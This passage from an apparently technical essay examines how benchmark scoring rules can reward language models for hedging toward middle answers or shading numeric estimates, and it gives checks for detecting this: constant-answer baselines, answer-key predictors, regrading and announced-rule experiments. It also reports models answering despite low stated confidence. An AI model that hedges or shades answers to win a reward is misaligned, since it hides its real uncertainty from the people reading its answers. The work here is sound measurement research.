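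The raw samples remained much too close together. For lipophilicity, their standard deviation averaged 0.128, while the typical error was 0.776, six times as large. For hydration energy, the ratio was nearly eight. On the kernels, the new reward's samples fell on both sides of the truth for 53.6% of questions, up from 37.7% under squared error. Twelve samples that matched the real uncertainty would do so about 85% of the time, since the truth would be the highest or lowest of the 13 numbers in only two cases out of 13. Fine-tuning had a better CRPS than the new reward on the kernels, 0.307 against 0.339, because the new reward's narrower samples missed a few difficult cases badly.

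A small part of this narrowness comes from the self-pairs, which understate the spread by one twelfth when there are 12 samples. If a model assigns 90% probability to one of two possible values, its reward with 12 samples is highest when it gives that value about 94% of the time. With four samples, the reward is highest when it gives that value every time. Another possible cause is repetition, because the code tasks had 6,000 training examples and a full run could go through them about 13 times. A model that has memorized the right number is rewarded for having no spread, and its answers to new questions may then vary too little as well. Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once in their 2025 experiments for a similar reason.

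### A weather model tuned on the CRPS

Weather forecasters have long run a model several times to see how far the results diverge, so scoring samples together suits them. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tune their global model, WeatherCraft, on the "fair" CRPS, which leaves out comparisons of a forecast with itself. They generate two forecasts from the same starting weather and score them as a pair.

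This method trains the model directly by passing the error signal back through it, without leave-one-out credit. On 1,081 start dates from 2020 to 2022, tuning lowered the CRPS of five-day forecasts from 0.153 to 0.144 and of 15-day forecasts from 0.248 to 0.242. GenCast, a slower model, scored 0.240 at 15 days. Tuning also made the average of the model's forecasts slightly more accurate. The gains are modest, and the researchers tested the model on the same score they had used to tune it.

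WeatherCraft also has a separate reinforcement learning stage, which rewards forecasts for catching extreme heat and cold. The reward scores each simulated run by itself, so only a penalty for departing from the original model protects the spread between runs.

### Whether any of this removes a hedge

In theory, a proper score removes the reason to hedge or shade an answer. The experiments provide less evidence of this than their calibration results suggest, because most of them involved no hedging that a proper score could remove. Khan and colleagues compared the CRPS and Brier rewards with exact match, which never favours an unlikely middle level. Damani and colleagues also started from exact match, and neither study included a reward that gave credit for near misses.

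The squared-error experiments are the closest comparison, because squared error favours a compromise. After fine-tuning, the kernel predictions had a spread of 0.014 milliseconds. Training on squared error reduced this to 0.001 milliseconds, while training on CRPS left it at 0.005. This is good evidence that rewarding single answers suppresses spread in practice, and that scoring the samples together preserves some of it.

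A narrow spread could still be centred on an honest estimate. The clearest test would be a question with two clusters of likely answers, where squared error favours a number between them that is almost certainly wrong. Park and colleagues trained on artificial data of this kind, but they measured the results by rank correlation and the error of the average prediction. Neither measure can show whether the samples formed two clusters or one between them.

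Good calibration doesn't show that a model isn't hedging. A model that used the overall shares of low, medium and high risk as its probabilities for every contract would be perfectly calibrated without having read any of them. An experiment on hedging needs questions whose probabilities the designer knows, such as invented contracts in which a hidden coin toss decides the crucial clause. Training one copy of a model on half marks and another on the ranked probability score (RPS), then counting how often each puts "medium" first, would directly measure how the scoring rule affects hedging.

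Developers can benefit from a model trained to report distributions even before anyone has run that experiment. If the model reports 40% low, 20% medium and 40% high, ordinary code can work out the single answer a particular user needs, much as Lukasik and colleagues did with sampled answers. The training reward then doesn't have to favour one answer over another.

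## Testing a benchmark for rewarded hedging and shading

A benchmark team can look for rewarded hedging and shading with five checks, listed roughly from least to most work. Scoring constant answers requires only the answer key, while announcing different grading rules requires several new runs of every model.

### Scoring constant answers

Suppose the true levels on a five-level scale are 1 on 10% of questions, 2 on 20%, 3 on 40%, 4 on 20% and 5 on 10%. The table shows the average mark for giving the same level on every question. Always giving 4 earns the same as always giving 2, and always giving 5 earns the same as always giving 1.

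| Constant answer | Exact match | Half marks for a neighbour | Evenly falling credit | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A model that always answers 3 is exactly right 40% of the time and within one level of the correct answer 80% of the time. So a team that reports 80% within-one accuracy as a success may be describing a model whose answers don't depend on the questions.

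The best constant answer can be the least common one, as in the contracts example, so the team should try every level or, for numeric answers, a fine grid of values. For predicted changes, those values should include zero.

This check can understate the problem if the team tries only one constant for the whole benchmark. A model can recognize the type of question and give the usual answer for that type, so each type needs its own constant. But if a type has very few questions, the check can overstate the problem. With five equally likely answers and 50 questions, the most common answer is correct for about 27% of the questions on average instead of 20%, and no model could know that answer in advance. The team can avoid this error by choosing the constant on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

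### Correcting scores for the baseline

Once the team knows the constant-answer baseline b, it can rescale every score:

corrected score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Zero now means no better than the best constant answer, and 1 still means perfect. On the five-level scale, a within-one accuracy of 85% becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.25, and an exact accuracy of 55% also becomes 0.25. For a penalty such as the RPS, where a perfect score is zero, the equivalent formula is 1 − penalty/baseline penalty.

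In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to a test of spatial and physical reasoning. A program draws each picture and calculates the answers, so the answer key contains no human judgement. Each picture has five questions, meant to get harder. For a stack of blocks, the fourth asks whether the stack will tip and, if so, at which joint. The fifth asks whether it would be stable without the top block. This question has only two possible answers, so it is easier to guess correctly without looking at the picture.

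Across the whole test, all sixteen models had higher raw accuracy on the fifth question than on the fourth, which contradicts the intended order. The table shows the correction for Claude Sonnet 5, using the average baseline for each question.

| Question | Constant-answer baseline | Raw accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct observation | 31.6% | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| 2. Spatial relation | 44.8% | 68.8% | 43.5% |
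| 3. Measurement | 25.9% | 50.2% | 32.8% |
| 4. Several steps combined | 27.5% | 37.7% | 14.1% |
| 5. Effect of a change | 41.4% | 47.4% | 10.2% |

The raw scores are higher on question 2 than on question 1, and higher on question 5 than on question 4, but the corrected scores fall at every step. Jawaid and colleagues corrected each kind of picture separately, so their own figures differ slightly. They found that, after correction, seven of the ten commercially hosted models did worse on question 5 than on question 4, and four of those seven fell below the baseline on question 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, the three best models overall, still did better on question 5. The correction restored the intended order for most of these models, and the last step may really be easier for the strongest ones.

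Correcting scores can also make a benchmark seem better at separating models than it is. The hosted models' raw averages spanned 27.6 points and their corrected averages 45.9. Most of that increase comes from dividing by 1 − b, which widens any gap by about half when the average baseline is 34.2%. The division increases random error by the same factor, so the models are no easier to tell apart. With a single baseline, the correction can't change the order of models that answered the same questions. If the team corrects each group of questions separately and then averages, groups with high baselines count for more. An extra right answer counts ten times as much in a group where the constant earns 90% as in one where it earns nothing.

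Cai and colleagues used a different adjustment, correcting for random guessing, which left a few of their models with scores below zero. If option B is right on 40% of four-option questions, always answering B earns a chance-adjusted score of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, but zero under the constant-answer correction.

### Training a predictor on the answer key

A trained predictor can find patterns that a constant answer misses. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a way to do this for benchmarks about images and videos:

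1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without the images or videos.
3. Score it on the fifth part, then repeat with each part in turn.
4. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any of this training.

The difference estimates how much a model could learn from the test's own regularities. For VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, the procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor. These are the scores, in percent:

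| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| VSI-Bench, numeric | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

A model that never saw a video earned 46% of the marks on VSI-Bench's numeric questions. One reason is that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. Another is that VSI-Bench averages each score over ten error tolerances, so an answer of "2" when the truth is 3, which is 33% off, falls within four of them and earns 0.4.

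Models can learn such patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so a reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned about using the videos.

A small gain from training doesn't prove that a benchmark requires the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training did not improve the predictor, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge. A stronger predictor might also gain more. A random split can make a benchmark look more predictable than it is by putting questions about the same room in both the training and test parts, though keeping each room's questions together lowered the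 gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Gains on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

The experiment doesn't show whether the predictor scores well because the answers are predictable or because the grading is generous. To tell these apart, a designer can also score the predictor's stored answers under exact matching. The predictor may also understate how well a hedging model could score, because it is trained to write the correct answer. To estimate that higher score, the designer can use the spread of answers to similar questions in the training parts to calculate which answer has the highest expected score.

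When the check finds a problem, the designer can rewrite questions, balance the answers or remove the most predictable items. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions using hand-written filters. The fine-tuned video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. Brown and colleagues didn't rerun the predictor on the reduced set, which could have new patterns of its own. In a forecasting benchmark, knowing how often things happen is part of the skill, so the designer doesn't need to remove predictable items and can use the predictor's score as a baseline for models to beat.

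### Regrading stored answers

The third check marks the same answers again under a different rule. Kalai and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions without being told how the answers would be marked. The table gives their average marks with no penalty for a wrong answer and with a penalty of one full point.

| Model | No penalty | One point off per wrong answer |
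|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 moves from last to second. It answered about 30% of the questions wrongly, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4.

There is no need to choose one or two penalties by hand. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a single number describes every rule of this type:

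(marks for declining − marks for a wrong answer) / (marks for a right answer − marks for a wrong answer)

This value is the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. Two rules with the same value always rank models identically, so regrading at values from 0 to 1 covers every such rule. Based on the rounded figures above, Claude Opus 4.5 overtakes GPT-5 at a value of roughly 0.46.

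The same approach works for near misses. Suppose a model on the five-level scale is exactly right 55% of the time and off by one level another 20% of the time. If a near miss earns c, the model scores 0.55 + 0.20c, while always answering 3 scores 0.40 + 0.40c. Always answering 3 scores higher once c exceeds 0.75.

If regrading changes the models' ranking, that doesn't show that any of them hedged. One model may be more precise and another more reliable at a distance, as in Carstensen's comparison of chart readers. A stable ranking doesn't show that the rule doesn't reward hedging either, because all the models may hedge to the same extent. Regrading shows only what a rule rewards in answers that already exist.

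The check requires keeping the models' full replies. Jawaid and colleagues stored the replies before extracting any answers, so they could later add a second grading stage that accepted correct answers in unexpected wording. Every model's score rose, and the ranking stayed the same.

### Comparing answers with stated probabilities

In the fourth check, the team asks the model for its probabilities as well as its answer. They use the probabilities to work out which answer is most likely and which has the highest expected score, then see which one the model gave. Only questions where the two differ are informative. Suppose an answer one level off earns half marks. If a model gives medium risk a probability of 60% and low and high risk 20% each, "medium" is both the most likely answer and the one with the highest expected score. If it gives medium 20% and the other two 40% each, "medium" is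 the least likely answer but still has the highest expected score, so choosing it suggests that the model is hedging.

To test for shading, the team can ask the model for its median estimate in a separate request and divide its graded answer by that median. Percentage error rewards answers below the median, so a ratio that is usually below 1 would be consistent with shading, though a general tendency to answer low would produce the same pattern.

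The experiments so far have tested a simpler choice, whether to answer at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost λ points. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a ten-point penalty. When the penalty was ten points or more, ten models' decisions matched their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

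Agreement of this kind isn't always a good sign, because a model that wrongly claims to be 99% sure and then answers is acting consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement rate, 62%, but its stated confidence was off by 73 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode had the lowest rate, 12%, and the smallest calibration error of the ten models. Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. All ten scores improved, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004. But none rose above zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidences were too high.

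Moon found a similarly weak link in small open models. The models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence exceeded the threshold than when it fell short. But this gap disappeared when a simpler, less accurate program graded the replies, partly because that program missed most of the replies in which a model declined without saying so in its first sentence.

Sampling many answers is another way to estimate a model's belief. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead trains a small predictor to estimate the mean, median and quantiles of a model's numeric answers from its internal activity, without generating any answers. Both methods recover the distribution of answers the model would give. If training has taught the model to say "medium" every time, that distribution contains only "medium", even if the model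 could have reported something about the two ends of the scale.

### Announcing different rules

The last check is to ask the model the same questions under different announced grading rules and measure how its answers change. If everything else stays the same, a consistent change shows the effect of the rule.

When Kalai and colleagues told models that declining would earn nothing and to make their best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed by a point or less. A strict benchmark that didn't announce its rule would have scored Claude Opus 4.5 nine points lower because of its caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

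Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found much less change in how often models declined to answer. The models kept answering nearly everything, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. This partly conflicts with Kalai and colleagues' finding that models declined more as the stakes rose. The two experiments used different models, questions and wording. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold outright, while Wang and colleagues left the model to work it out from the penalty. But the wording may not explain the disagreement, because a small side test by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties gave similar results.

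It helps to include scoring rules under which caution is a mistake. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used four settings on multiple-choice questions. In the first two, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the last two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. If refusing earns nothing, a model should answer when it is more than 89%, 80%, 20% or 11% sure, respectively. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse in the last two settings. According to Moon, the models refused more as the penalty grew, but did not consistently make the choices that would have earned the most. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision separately or split it into steps.

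*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave eleven models an "I don't know" option and penalties of up to 100 points. According to Moon, the stated penalties only partly changed how often models declined to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a convenient form of the rule for such tests, in which one number, the threshold, sets all the marks. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and "I don't know" earns zero.

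Moon's experiment shows how easily this check can mislead. With the threshold fixed at 75% and no line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain", the average rate of declining ranged from 9% to 35% depending on how the instructions were worded. A line that allowed "I don't know" but stated no threshold produced a rate of 55%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% in the standard wording lowered the rate by 5.5 points. A team that changed the rule and the wording together could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

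Averages can also hide inconsistent decisions. A model that follows the rule, and whose beliefs stay fixed, would never decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Moon found this kind of inconsistency on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model. In another test, the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve small models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still had little effect on how often they declined real questions.

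All of these experiments are about declining to answer. A search found none that told models about a tolerance band or credit for a neighbouring level and then measured whether the numbers or levels they gave changed. The frontier models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may respond more strongly.

A team could run the missing experiment on its own benchmark. For the contracts, it would tell each model in one run that answers must match exactly, and in another that a near miss earns half marks. It would use the same sentence structure for both announcements and compare how often each model answers "medium". Running each prompt twice would show how many answers change by chance. For numeric answers, a stronger test is to compare two scoring rules that reward shading in opposite directions. Given the beliefs about the software project, dividing the error by the true value rewards an answer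 of 10 hours, while dividing it by the answer rewards 100. A model that just tends to guess low would do so under both rules.

### Telling a rewarded hedge from honest uncertainty

Combining the last two checks narrows down why a model gave a middling answer, which the answer alone doesn't show. The table covers a model that answers "medium" when told in the prompt that a near miss earns half marks.

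| Stated probabilities (low, medium, high) | Answer when the prompt announces exact matching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Medium | Its honest best guess |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Low or high | A hedge that the announced rule produced |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Medium | A habit, perhaps from training, or a failure to use the rule |

The answer "medium" in the second row is a problem because it hides the model's uncertainty from the reader, who would take it for a claim that the risk is moderate. The uncertainty itself isn't a fault, since nobody can do better than 40% on such a contract, and the model may be equally good at reading contracts in the first two rows.

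The table relies on the stated probabilities being roughly right, which can be tested against the answer key. When the model gives "medium" a probability of 60%, about 60% of those contracts should be medium. If only 20% are, the model's probabilities also lean too far toward the middle. An answer that looks like an honest best guess may then be a hedge that affects the model's probabilities as well as its answers, or it may be an ordinary mistake. Comparing the model before and after training on near-miss credit can help distinguish the two, because hedging learned from the reward should be rarer before that training.
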